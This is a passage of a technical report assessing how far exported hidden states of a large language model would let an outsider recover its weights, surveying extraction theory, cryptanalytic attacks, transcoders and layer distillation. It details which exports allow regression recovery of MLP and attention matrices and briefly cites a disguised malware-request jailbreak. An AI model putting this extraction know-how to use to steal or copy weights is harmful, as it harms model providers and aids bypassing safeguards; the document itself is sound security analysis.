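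An attention layer's matrices can vary more without changing its outputs. Each head multiplies a token's vector by one matrix to get a query and by another to get a key. The dot product of one token's query with an earlier token's key is a score, and softmax turns the scores into numbers that add up to one. The head uses these numbers to take a weighted average of a third set of vectors, the values, and an output projection maps the result back into the residual stream. The scores depend only on the product of the query and key matrices, so an invertible change to one matrix has no effect if the inverse change is made to the other. The value matrix and the output projection can also change together in this way without affecting the head's output.

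*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes when these changes and reordering the heads are the only changes that preserve the function. For attention without position encoding, this holds if every matrix has full rank and no two heads compute the same scores. With 128 numbers per head, as in Llama 3, each invertible change has 16,384 free entries. But most current models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. Tran and colleagues show that this rotation, which comes between the query and key matrices, stops most changes from cancelling. The only changes that still cancel rotate and rescale the coordinates two at a time, which leaves 128 free numbers.

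None of this protects a provider, because a functionally equivalent set of weights works just as well. Jagielski and colleagues call exact recovery of the original weights a strawman, since inputs and outputs can't show which equivalent set is the original. They treat recovering any equivalent set as the hardest realistic goal.

Rescaling makes a practical difference only to tools that rank a model's components by their gradients. Kim removed the 22 lowest-ranked attention heads from a small language classifier and from a rescaled version that made identical predictions. The two rankings differed on four heads. One pruned model scored 94.84% and the other 50.92%, about the same as guessing. A thief could avoid this problem by first balancing the scales of the paired matrices. In every case Kim tested, balancing led to the same decisions for both versions.

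Exported residual-stream vectors also fix the coordinates for every layer. Logits alone can't distinguish a model from one with a rotated residual stream, so without these vectors, two neighbouring layers recovered separately might use different coordinates. With them, a recipient could work on layers 12 and 13 independently and then join the results.

### How far each export divides the problem

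The table goes from the easiest case for an attacker to the hardest, for a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 70B.

| Exported data | What the recipient has to solve | Unknowns in each problem |
|---|---|---|
| MLP input and output, plus every neuron's gate and up sums | Linear regressions, one row of a matrix at a time | 8,192 or 28,672 |
| MLP input and output, plus every neuron's final value | A linear regression for each row of D, and a small nonlinear problem for each neuron | 28,672 and 16,384 |
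| (c) MLP input and output | One nonlinear problem | 705 million |
| (d) with vectors between attention and MLP | An attention problem and an MLP problem for each layer | 151 million and 705 million |
| (d) with one vector per layer | Attention and MLP together, for each layer | 856 million |
| Vectors from layer 40, matched to their text | 40 layers at once | 35 billion |
| (a) Shuffled vectors from layer 40 | 40 layers at once, without matched inputs | 35 billion |

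Exporting values from inside a layer makes the largest difference. A recipient who has the inputs x and the gate sums Gx can find G with the same kind of calculation that recovers the output matrix, and about 8,200 tokens are enough. The same applies to U. The recipient can then compute every neuron's final value and fit D by regression from about 28,700 tokens. The exported values also fix the order and scale of the neurons, so the recipient would get the original matrices, apart from rounding.

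Exporting queries, keys and values would likewise expose the attention weights. Each is the layer's normalised input multiplied by a weight matrix, so regression recovers all three matrices. The recipient can then compute each head's output, and one more regression against the attention step's output gives the output projection. Rotation of the queries and keys is only a slight obstacle, because the recipient knows each token's position and can undo the rotation if the model uses standard angles. Providers already cache keys and values to avoid recomputing them as a text grows. Releasing that cache along with residual-stream vectors would let the recipient recover the key and value matrices in every layer.

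Even without the queries or keys, the attention weights reveal a lot about the product of the query and key matrices. *Provably learning a multi-head attention layer* (Chen and Li, 2024) uses the fact that the logarithm of the ratio of two attention weights is the difference between two scores. The scores are linear in that product, so each ratio gives a linear equation for it.

Neither transcoders nor SAEs trained on the residual stream need any of these internal values, so a provider could withhold them without affecting either kind of research.

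An export of type (d) gives every layer its own set of equations. About 104,000 tokens supply as many equations as there are unknowns in all 80 layers combined. With only the text and the final hidden state, this would take more than 8 million tokens. More importantly, type (d) splits the 80-layer problem into separate one-layer problems.

An export with one vector per layer omits the hidden state between attention and the MLP. Subtracting the vector that enters a layer from the one that leaves it gives the sum of the attention output and the MLP output. The recipient can't separate the two outputs, and doesn't know the MLP's input either, because it includes the attention output. Including the intermediate vectors would double the export to about 2.6 petabytes and split the recovery of each layer's weights into two simpler problems.

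The first token of a text is an exception. It can only attend to itself, so its attention weight is always one and the attention output is a linear function of the input. This would help an attacker if texts started with many different tokens, but many models put the same marker at the start of every text. The first hidden state in a given layer is then always the same vector and provides only one example.

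If the provider exports vectors from layer 40, the middle layer, with their text, the recipient has to work out the weights of 40 layers at once. Outsiders who can get logits already have a similar problem with 80 layers, so the export halves the number of layers and reveals 8,192 numbers per token. If the provider also exported layer 20, the recipient could work on the first 20 layers separately from the next 20.

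Shuffling, as in type (a), removes the equations, because each equation needs an input paired with its output. If someone swapped the embeddings of "cat" and "dog" and also swapped the two words throughout the text, the shuffled vectors would stay the same even though the model had changed.

### What theory shows about a single MLP

Mathematicians have studied plain ReLU networks much more than gated ones. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove that every plain ReLU architecture with input and hidden layers at least two neurons wide has an open set of weights that the network's function determines, up to reordering and rescaling the hidden neurons. An open set has positive volume, so these weights are not isolated cases. They also show that the number of independent ways to vary the function equals the number of parameters minus the number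 of hidden neurons, as expected, because each hidden neuron can be rescaled without changing the function.

The "most" in Grillo and Montúfar's title refers to architectures, not weights. They also construct open sets of networks in which no neuron is superfluous, yet the weights can vary continuously without changing the function. Their theorem assumes that the function is known for every input, whereas an export covers a finite sample. *Learning Linear Attention in Polynomial Time* (2024) offers a certificate that a particular dataset determines a model's parameters, up to equivalence, but it applies to attention without softmax, a much simpler mechanism than the one in commercial models.

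Finding the weights is harder than showing that they are determined. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) explains that every known method for learning a network with one hidden layer in polynomial time (time that grows as a fixed power of the network's size) makes assumptions about the weights. A common assumption is that the neurons' input weight vectors are linearly independent. An MLP with 28,672 neurons and 8,192 inputs can't satisfy this, because a space of 8,192 dimensions can contain at most 8,192 linearly independent vectors.

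Li and colleagues study networks with one hidden layer of moderate size, where the inputs are random Gaussian vectors and each output has a small amount of random noise. They prove that an efficient method for learning every such network from this data would also give a fast quantum algorithm for a lattice problem that cryptographers believe has none. This holds even if the method only has to predict slightly better than always guessing the average output.

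Exported vectors contain rounding errors instead of Gaussian noise, so the result does not apply directly. Without any noise, the question is open. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) reports that no known algorithm learns all networks with one hidden layer in polynomial time from random examples. It also cites an algorithm that does learn them if the attacker can choose the inputs, but the recipient of a stored export cannot choose them.

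### What theory shows about attention

The choice of inputs matters at least as much for attention. Chen and Li gave the first guarantee for learning a softmax attention layer from random examples. Their algorithm uses whole sequences and the layer's output at every position, which is roughly what an export of type (d) provides if it includes the vectors between attention and MLP. The guarantee applies when the input entries are random +1s and −1s and the weights meet several non-degeneracy conditions.

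Their algorithm first correlates inputs with outputs to get a rough estimate of the sum of all the heads' value-output matrices. It then looks for sequences on which all the heads happen to attend to the same tokens, which it can recognise because the output is close to a simple linear function of that sum. The attention weights on these sequences give linear equations that the score matrices of all the heads must satisfy. After refining both estimates, it tries many combinations of candidate score matrices, fits the value-output matrices for each combination by regression, and keeps the combination that best predicts new examples.

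The heads rarely all agree by chance, and every extra head makes it less likely. With sequences of k tokens, width d and m heads, the running time is

(kd)^O(m³)

and the number of examples also grows exponentially with m. Llama 3.1 70B has 64 heads, and 64³ is 262,144, so the algorithm is far out of reach for a model of that size. Chen and Li also show that in the worst case, exponential growth with the number of heads is probably unavoidable, even for sequences of two tokens. Their hard examples violate the non-degeneracy conditions, though, so a much faster algorithm might exist for well-behaved weights.

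Choosing the inputs makes the problem far easier. In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) recover a single attention head with a number of queries proportional to d². They first submit sequences of one vector, where the attention weight is always one, so the output directly reveals the value weights. They then submit sequences of two vectors. With only two scores, softmax reduces to an S-shaped function, which they can invert to turn each answer into a linear equation.

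Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, extend this to H heads. They submit one vector followed by m copies of another, for various values of m, and subtract the output for a single copy. The difference is

Σₕ cₕrₕ/(m + rₕ)

where cₕ and rₕ depend on the weights of head h. From 2H values of m they can work out every term in the sum, which separates the heads. The full procedure takes 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries, each returning a single number. For 64 heads at a width of 8,192 that would be about 17 billion, which is a very large number but nothing like an exponential one.

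These results assume exact arithmetic and the freedom to submit any vectors. Kim and Kim show that, under suitable conditions, small errors in the outputs cause proportional errors in the recovered weights, but the constant of proportionality can be arbitrarily large. Users of a real model can submit only tokens, and they have little control over the resulting vectors after the first layer.

### Why depth makes recovery harder

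With two hidden layers, the negative results hold even without noise. Chen and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every such ReLU network from Gaussian inputs and exact outputs, provided that a certain problem from lattice cryptography is as hard as researchers think. Their result needs no such assumption for methods that use only averages over the data, as most known methods do. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some networks beyond a certain fixed depth remain hard to learn even when the learner can choose the inputs.

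There is little theory on full transformer layers. Chen and Li list as an open question whether anyone can efficiently learn attention followed by an MLP from random examples, which is the problem that type (d) poses when it includes one vector per layer. Kim and Kim solve a version with chosen inputs by submitting a sequence and its negative, then subtracting the two outputs. The attention weights are the same for both, and ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, so the ReLU cancels and leaves a linear function of the attention output. This does not work for gated MLPs, because the product of the gate and the up sum doesn't cancel in the same way.

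Weights in deep layers can also be fully determined in principle but impossible to measure. Konda (2026), in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, proves that for a stack of single-head attention layers, the function almost always determines each layer's scores. But when the query and key matrices are multiplied by a small factor t, the effect of layer i's query and key weights on the output shrinks as

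t^(2·3^(i−1) − 1)

For the first four layers, the powers are 1, 5, 17 and 53. Leaving out constants, a factor of 0.5 would reduce the fourth layer's influence to about 10⁻¹⁶, which is near the limit of 64-bit arithmetic and far below what 16-bit vectors can record. The influence shrinks because each layer averages the token vectors, which makes them more alike and leaves the next layer less to act on. Konda's stack has no residual stream. In a real transformer, the residual stream carries each vector forward, so the loss is probably much milder. A hidden state from just after the layer in question would avoid the problem, so an export of every layer reveals much more than an equally large export from the top layer.

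### Worst cases and trained models

A hardness theorem shows that no efficient method works for every network of a given kind, and a few hard networks are enough to make that true. Chen and colleagues build their hard networks from functions such as parity, which records whether an odd number of inputs in a secret subset are on. A guess that gets all but one member of the subset right predicts no better than a random guess, so the attacker can't tell when they are getting close. A trained layer is unlikely to contain anything like this, because training works by making many small improvements.

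Transcoders have succeeded in approximating trained MLPs, which supports this view. In the worst case described by Li and colleagues, even doing better than a constant guess is infeasible, so trained MLPs are evidently not among the worst cases, at least on vectors from ordinary text. But approximating an MLP is much easier than recovering its weights, so the success of transcoders is not evidence that anyone can recover them.

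Jagielski and colleagues cite a result that deep networks with random weights, not just specially constructed ones, are hard to learn. Methods in the same class, which use averages, need a number of examples exponential in the network's depth. Trained weights aren't random, so this result doesn't settle whether trained networks are hard to learn either. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) concludes that current theory can't quantify the limits of extraction. So neither these hardness results nor the theorems about chosen inputs establish whether an export is safe.

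The attacks that recover exact weights depend on conditions that a stored export doesn't meet. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, assume that the attacker can submit any input, that the network computes with 64-bit precision, and that every neuron is a ReLU. They regard only the last assumption as fundamental. Their method looks for inputs at which a single neuron switches on, where the slope of the output changes abruptly. SiLU has no such points because its slope changes smoothly.

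Someone with stored data can also learn a layer's function only for the kinds of hidden states that ordinary text produces. As with the output matrix, an export reveals almost nothing about weights that act on directions in which the hidden states hardly vary. This gap would matter most to someone looking for inputs that defeat the original model's safeguards, since those inputs may produce vectors unlike any in the export.

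## Experiments that recover exact parameters

Since 2018, researchers have shown how to recover the exact weights of small neural networks without direct access to them. This work is usually called cryptanalytic extraction because its methods come from code-breaking. The attacker chooses inputs, observes the results, and deduces the weights. Nearly all of the work concerns ReLU networks. Some studies gave the attacker gradients, others gave only outputs or predicted labels, and one gave hidden activations, so together they indicate how an export of hidden states might help an attacker.

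### How a kink reveals a neuron

A network of ReLU neurons is piecewise linear because each neuron replaces negative numbers with zero. The network's output changes at a steady rate until a neuron switches on or off, which changes the slope. Each change in slope comes from one neuron and reveals that neuron's weights.

Take a network with two inputs and one neuron:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3 × ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 4) + 1

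On one side of the line 2x₁ + x₂ = 4, the output is always 1. On the other side, it rises by 6 for each unit of x₁ and by 3 for each unit of x₂. An attacker who measures these slopes learns that the neuron's two input weights are in the ratio 2 to 1. The line where the slope changes gives the constant. It passes through (2, 0), so if the weights are 2 and 1, the constant must be −4. The attacker can't separate the input weights from the output weight of 3, but any rescaled version that keeps the same line and slopes gives the same outputs.

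The attacker cannot tell from the kink alone which side the neuron is active on. The neuron ReLU(−2x₁ − x₂ + 4), with the same output weight, has its kink in the same place, and the slopes there change by the same 6 and 3. With a single neuron, the attacker could see which side is flat, but in a larger network the other neurons add slopes on both sides. Finding the active side of every neuron turned out to be one of the hardest parts of the problem.

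### From gradients to labels

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) studies services that explain a decision by returning its gradient, which shows how strongly each input variable affected the result. This gives an attacker the slopes directly. The paper proves that an algorithm can learn a ReLU network with one hidden layer from its gradients at chosen points. Each gradient contains one slope for every input variable, so the number of queries does not grow with the number of variables.

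This result does not apply to a bulk export, which contains no gradients. Gradients also seem to matter less to an attacker who trains an imitation instead of solving for the weights. When Jagielski and colleagues trained a copy to match the original's gradients as well as its outputs, the copy's agreement with the original on a set of small clothing pictures rose only from 95% to 96.5%.

Their main attack needs only outputs, because an attacker can estimate a slope from two nearby points. In the example above, the output is 1 at (2, 0) and 1.6 at (2.1, 0), so the slope is 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. They tested this on networks with one hidden layer, trained to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. For a network with 100,000 parameters, the copy gave the same label as the original on 99.98% of the test images. But about one slope estimate in 10,000 was wrong. A wrong weight also made the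 neuron's constant wrong, which affected every calculation involving that neuron. In the worst case, agreement fell to 80%. Keeping the recovered weights and training the remaining parameters brought it back to 99.75%.

Jagielski and colleagues explain why deeper networks are harder to recover. The kinks of all the layers appear together, and the attacker can't easily tell which layer each one belongs to. The attacker controls the network's input but not what the later layers receive. Small errors in the recovered first layer also cause larger errors in the second.

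In 2020, Carlini and colleagues avoided these problems by recovering one layer at a time. Once an attacker has recovered the first layer, they can calculate the second layer's inputs and recover that layer next. This requires great accuracy, so the researchers added a refinement step that reduced the relative error in a layer's weights from about 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻¹¹. The deepest network they extracted had three hidden layers and only 1,110 parameters. Some of their copies matched the original's output to within about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ on almost every input, even though their alignment procedure, which reorders and rescales the neurons, could not match the copies' weights to the original's.

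Exported hidden states would make peeling unnecessary, because the recipient would already have the input to every exported layer, with no accumulated error. But the 2020 attack also relies on moving that input towards a kink, which a recipient of stored vectors can't do.

The computing needed for the 2020 attack grows exponentially with the number of neurons, because the attack has to search for their signs. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023), Canales-Martínez and colleagues found the signs much faster by examining 200 kinks for each neuron and taking a vote. One test used a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, or about 1.2 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In the seventh layer, they got 253 of the 256 signs right, taking just under four minutes per neuron on average.

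All of these attacks use numerical outputs, and researchers had assumed that returning only a label would prevent them. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, showed that it does not. They search for inputs at which the label changes, and use the slope of the boundary between labels in place of the slope of the output. The computing required is roughly

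n × 2^(n² + n + k)

steps for n neurons in k hidden layers. Four neurons in one layer take about 8 million steps, but 20 neurons would take about 10¹²⁸. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) removes this exponential cost. In its test on a CIFAR-10 network, the method found every neuron's sign correctly, but the test started from kinks that the researchers assumed they had already located.

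The table compares the attacks that recovered all of a network's weights.

| Study | What the attacker sees | Network | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | Outputs | 100,000 parameters, one hidden layer | 1.2 million | Same label on 99.98% of test images |
| Jagielski and colleagues, with some training | Outputs | 400,000 parameters, one hidden layer | 4.8 million | Same label on 99.31% of test images |
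| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | Outputs | 100,480 parameters, one hidden layer | 3.0 million | Largest weight error 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | Outputs | 4,020 parameters, two hidden layers | 370,000 | Largest weight error 1.1 × 10⁻¹² |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | Outputs | 1,110 parameters, three hidden layers | 230,000 | Largest weight error 7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Chen and colleagues | Labels | 100,489 parameters, one hidden layer | 107 million | Largest weight error 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
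| Chen and colleagues | Labels | 2,059 parameters, two hidden layers | 5.9 million | Largest weight error 7 × 10⁻⁷ |

Parameter counts can be misleading because the number of neurons determines most of the difficulty of extraction. The largest network that Chen and colleagues extracted had 25,120 inputs but only four neurons. A copy can also have inaccurate weights even when its labels closely match the original's. When Carlini and colleagues ran the attack by Jagielski and colleagues on one of their own 100,480-parameter networks, the largest error in a weight was about 0.3.

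### Training larger networks and merging their neurons

*Expand-and-Cluster* (2023) trains several student networks on the original network's inputs and outputs instead of searching for kinks. Each student has more neurons than the original. A student that imitates the original almost perfectly should contain a version of each of the original's neurons, along with some redundant ones. The neurons that match across students are probably the original ones, so the method groups similar neurons, merges each group into one neuron, and discards the rest.

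The largest fully connected networks in the experiments were trained on MNIST and had three hidden layers of 30 neurons each. The rebuilt networks had almost exactly the right number of neurons, and their logits differed from the originals' by about 0.0001. The method also identified all but a small fraction of the small artificial networks it was tested on.

This method is the closest of these to what the recipient of an export could do, because it learns from examples. An export of type (c) would supply the examples for a single MLP. However, the students must fit them almost perfectly. If the students had three times as many neurons as the original, as in the MNIST experiment, each student for an MLP in Llama 3.1 70B would have about 2.1 billion parameters. Training networks of that size is affordable, but nobody has shown that they would fit well enough for their neurons to match.

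### An attack with access to hidden activations

Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, come closest to testing what hidden states add. They designed their attack for someone who sees only labels, but built it on earlier code that also uses information from inside the network. They say this code reads logit differences, exact gradients, hidden activations, the true weights of earlier layers, and even the true weights of the neuron it is trying to recover.

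The hidden activations help sort the kinks by neuron, but they are not essential, because the earlier code includes a way to do this without them that takes more computation. The true weights of the earlier layers are used to compute the exact input to the layer under attack and how that input would change if the network's own input changed slightly. An export of every layer would provide the exact inputs but not how they would change.

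Exact inputs could be very useful in combination with kinks. If a neuron has weights w and constant b, then its kink lies where

w·h + b = 0

and h is the layer's input. Every hidden state on the kink supplies one linear equation. In a layer of width 8,192, a set of 8,192 independent points would determine w and b up to scale, which is no harder than recovering the output matrix. But a hidden state from ordinary text almost never lies exactly on a given neuron's kink, and the recipient would not know if it did. Attackers find kinks by moving the input and watching the output.

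Even with this help, the attack recovered much less than a working network. The largest targets were CIFAR-10 photograph classifiers, each with 832 neurons across four hidden layers. In the ReLU version, the attack found the weights of 499 neurons, up to scale and sign. These included nearly all the neurons in the first two layers and none in the last two. One likely reason is that an inactive ReLU neuron outputs zero, which hides the weights that later neurons apply to it.

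With Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero, the attack recovered 807 of the 832 neurons, including 58 of the 64 in the last hidden layer. A real attacker could not count on this result, because the program chose which candidates to keep by comparing them with the true weights.

Only about 54% of the signs were right, little better than chance. The researchers completed the networks by estimating the constants, fitting an output layer and training the parameters they had not recovered. The finished copies gave the same label as the originals on 56.4% of images for ReLU and 58.3% for Leaky ReLU, compared with 50.3% and 52.9% for students trained only on the original's labels. Knowing nearly all the weights up to scale and sign therefore raised agreement by five or six percentage points.

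On simpler artificial data, both the copies and the students agreed with the originals almost perfectly. One copy of a 256-neuron ReLU network gave the right label on every test input, even though the attack found only 139 of the neurons. On inputs unlike the data, that copy agreed with the original 43% of the time, compared with 33% for the student. In another experiment, when the researchers stopped using the true weights to find signs, the share of correct signs fell from 69% to 46%, but the finished copies still agreed with the originals on 99.7% of ordinary inputs on average.

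### What partial recovery is worth

In some cases an outsider needs to recover only one layer. The 2021 attack by Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues on a secret final layer is a precedent for attackers who know the exact hidden states, although it had ideal conditions because only that layer was unknown. Carlini and colleagues describe it as quite similar to their own recovery of the output matrix. Someone with an export of a closed model's final hidden states would be in nearly the same position to recover its output matrix, but not any earlier layer.

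In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) tested how useful it is to recover several layers. They studied attackers who measure a device's power consumption while it runs an image classifier. In their noise-free simulation, the attacker learns how many bits change each time the device adds another product to a running sum. This gives the attacker partial information about every step inside a layer, whereas an export normally shows only the vectors between layers.

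The attack required many more recorded runs for deeper networks. In a classifier with eight layers and about 550,000 weights, 5,000 runs were enough to build a copy as accurate as the original, but even 150,000 did not recover every weight exactly. A classifier with 11 layers and 9.7 million weights took about 20,000 runs. For ResNet-18, which has 21 layers but only slightly more weights, 200,000 runs and over $5,000 of computing were not enough. The number of runs needed grew roughly exponentially with depth, partly because the attacker must recover each layer before the next. With exported hidden states from every layer, the attacker would not have to recover the layers in order.

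When the attack failed partway through a network, the researchers kept the layers they had recovered, gave the others new random weights, and trained the result on labelled photographs. They measured how much data it took to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy. In all three classifiers, recovering more layers substantially reduced the data needed. Recovering more layers also made the copy more useful for finding altered images that fool the original. Copies of the eight-layer network made from 5,000 runs were as good for this purpose as the original's weights.

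Partial recovery of a language model might therefore save a competitor some training, but this experiment compared it with training from scratch. A competitor can already start from the complete weights of a strong open model. Recovered layers would be worth the trouble only if they were a better starting point, which the experiment does not test. The result matters more for someone who wants to attack the original, because an open model is not a close match to it. The recovered layers in these experiments were the early ones, which process the input, whereas the one component an outsider can easily recover from an export is the output matrix, at the other end of the model.

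### Which obstacles an export removes

Carlini and colleagues gave five reasons in 2024 why attacks on ReLU networks don't work on production language models. Users can submit only tokens, and the interfaces return numbers of limited precision. The models also use activation functions other than ReLU, contain attention, normalisation and residual connections, and are far larger than any network researchers have extracted.

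Tokens are an obstacle because an attacker can't submit a word that differs very slightly from "bank" and measure a slope. Exporting hidden states leaves most of this obstacle in place. Each layer receives a vector of numbers that could be varied slightly, but recipients see only the vectors that the text produced. They can't request the same vector with one entry changed, and usually no two exported vectors differ in only one entry. Suppose an MLP had the dimensions of those in Llama 3.1 70B but used plain ReLU neurons. To work out its slopes at some point from observed vectors, a recipient would need at least 8,193 vectors that all produce the same on/off pattern across its 28,672 neurons. Ordinary text would almost never supply such a set. The obstacle would largely disappear if a provider let researchers edit hidden states in the running model and record the results, as many interpretability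 experiments do.

SiLU has no kinks for recovery methods to find, and exporting hidden states does not change that. Kinks would be unnecessary if the export included each neuron's gate and up sums. Methods that train a copy, such as Expand-and-Cluster, do not search for kinks either, but they need a near-perfect fit, which is difficult to reach.

Hidden states help most with the architecture, because they let a recipient isolate each MLP. A recipient who has the vectors before and after an MLP can remove the residual connection by subtraction and account for the normalisation by rescaling. This leaves a network with one hidden layer, like those in the earliest extraction experiments. The method works only if the export includes the vectors between attention and the MLP. Recovering the attention weights would be a separate problem, and none of the networks in these experiments contained attention.

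The export also reduces the scale of the problem, but not by enough. A 70-billion-parameter model is about 700,000 times the size of the largest network that Carlini and colleagues extracted in 2020. A single MLP in that model, with 705 million parameters, is still about 7,000 times as large. The method that Jagielski and colleagues use to find signs also requires fewer neurons than inputs, but this MLP has 3.5 times as many neurons as inputs.

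An export gives an attacker more detail than an interface that returns a few rounded log-probabilities per token, because each exported vector contains 8,192 numbers. But each number typically has only 16 bits, and the 2020 attack assumed 64. Rounding to 16 bits can hide the effect of a small change in a weight. In the common half-precision format, the numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.008 apart, so adding 0.003 to 8 gives 8 again. In experiments by Qaiss and colleagues, two neighbouring values for a weight often led to exactly the same running sum, so the attacker could not tell which was right.

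The same rounding affects anyone who calculates an MLP's output by subtraction. If an entry of the residual stream is 8 and the MLP adds 0.003, the exported vectors show no change. An export that records the MLP's output before the model adds it to the residual stream preserves the small number. For the same layer, an export of type (c) that records outputs this way would therefore give an attacker more precise data than the residual-stream vectors in type (d), and would give researchers better data for training transcoders.

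## Experiments that train working copies of single layers

An outsider can reproduce most of what an MLP does without its exact weights. A transcoder is an approximate copy of one MLP, trained on the kind of data in an export of type (c), so published transcoders indicate roughly how accurate such a copy can be.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 features for each layer of the Qwen-3 models. For a model of width 8,192, a transcoder that size would have about 2.7 billion weights, nearly four times as many as one of the MLPs in Llama 3.1 70B. Transcoders need this many features because researchers want only a few to be active at a time. Someone who only wanted a copy could drop that requirement and train an ordinary gated MLP on the same input-output pairs. Transcoder results therefore probably understate how good a copy an outsider could make.

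### Measuring a copy's accuracy

McDougall and colleagues use two measures for Gemma Scope 2. One is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = mean squared error of the copy / mean squared error of always predicting the average output

A perfect copy has an FVU of 0, and a copy that ignores its input can do no better than 1. Because FVU squares the errors, a small FVU can correspond to a sizeable error. At an FVU of 0.1, the error is typically about 32% as large as the output's usual distance from its average.

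The other measure is how much the language model's loss rises when the copy replaces the original MLP. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A rise of 0.1 means these probabilities fall by about 10% on average.

Dunefsky and colleagues measured the rise in loss on 3.2 million tokens of web text, for three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. At the same number of active features, transcoders did at least as well as SAEs trained on the MLP's output, even though a transcoder has to predict that output from the MLP's input, while an SAE receives the output itself. In another test, GPT-2 Small had to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. With a transcoder in place of one MLP, the model recovered most but not all of its original performance.

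McDougall and colleagues trained transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They found that adding a skip connection, a matrix that maps the MLP's input straight to its output, lowered the FVU at a given number of active features. They also fine-tuned some of their networks inside the running model, penalising any change in its predictions. The recipient of an export couldn't do this fine-tuning, which requires gradients from all the later layers.

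The recipient of an export of type (c) also could not measure the rise in loss, because that requires running the whole model. They would have to rely on FVU, which can be misleading. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons in an MLP of Gemma 3 4B and trained a single matrix to correct the result. This copy had a much higher FVU than transcoders, but it kept the model's predictions closer to the original's. Some of what a transcoder learns to reproduce evidently has little effect on the model's behaviour.

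### Transcoder features that match real neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared transcoders with the weights of the MLPs they imitate. When a gated neuron is strongly active, it responds mainly to one direction in its input, which is either the sum or the difference of its gate and up weights. They counted a neuron as matched if some transcoder feature read from close to that direction and wrote close to the direction of the neuron's column in the down matrix, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a transcoder with 32,000 features matched 78% of the neurons, one with 256,000 matched 93%, and one with a million did no better.

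So a transcoder trained only to predict outputs also contains a rough estimate of many of the MLP's weights. The estimate can be very rough. A cosine similarity of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, while the attacks on small ReLU networks recovered weights to within a few billionths. Matches are also rare in early layers.

The researchers used the true weights to find the matches, but an outsider might be able to find many of them without the weights. Features that match neurons tend to reappear when the transcoder is retrained from a different random start. In the 32,000-feature transcoder, about 9,800 features reappeared, and about 7,600 of those matched neurons. An outsider could therefore train two transcoders and keep the features they have in common, much as Expand-and-Cluster does with its students, and roughly three-quarters of those features would match real neurons. They would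 be a far better starting guess for reconstructing an MLP's weights than random numbers, but it is not known whether an attacker could refine them into accurate weights.

### Replacing every MLP at once

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained cross-layer transcoders on two Anthropic models, an 18-layer research model and the closed commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, trained on about 3 billion tokens, and had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. A Haiku transcoder with 30 million features, trained on about 16 billion tokens, had an error of 21.7%.

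The team then replaced the output of every MLP in the research model with the transcoder's prediction. The resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The team used only prompts where the original model's prediction was correct but made with less than 80% confidence. These prompts were harder than average, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

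The replacement model still relied on the original's attention layers, embeddings and output matrix, none of which an outsider with only an export would have. The 50% therefore measures how well the copied MLPs work together when the rest of the model is the original.

Ameisen and colleagues do most of their analysis with a different version, the "local" replacement model, which does match the original exactly. It adds the reconstruction error back in, as Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains. Computing that error requires running the original on the same prompt, so this version can't serve as an independent copy.

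The copies were least reliable on unusual inputs. In one example, a user disguised a request for Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malware by scrambling its capitalization and spelling. At nearly all the scrambled tokens, the analysis consisted mainly of reconstruction errors. Ameisen and colleagues warn that even a transcoder with no error on its training text might compute a different function on other inputs, which would make it a poor tool for planning attacks on the original.

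Training these copies is cheap compared with training a language model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a transcoder with 2 million features covering all of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 takes about 210 hours to train on one H100, a high-end AI chip. For the 9-billion-parameter version, with 5 million features, they estimate 3,844 hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, the two runs would cost about $630 and $11,500.

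### Training new layers from a teacher's hidden states

Engineers also train replacement layers to make models cheaper to run. These layers have no sparsity requirement, so they are closer to what someone copying a model would build. Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues (2024), in *Puzzle*, describe how NVIDIA turned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 into a faster model with 51 billion parameters. For each of the 80 layers, they trained a range of cheaper alternatives, such as MLPs with fewer neurons. Each alternative received the hidden state that entered the original layer and learned to reproduce the one that left it. The training minimised

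squared error of the new layer's output / squared size of the original layer's output

Each new layer took its input from the original model, so the team could train all the new layers in parallel. An export of type (d) contains the hidden states this method uses, even if it includes only one vector per layer. The method doesn't require the vectors between attention and the MLP, which are important for reconstructing weights.

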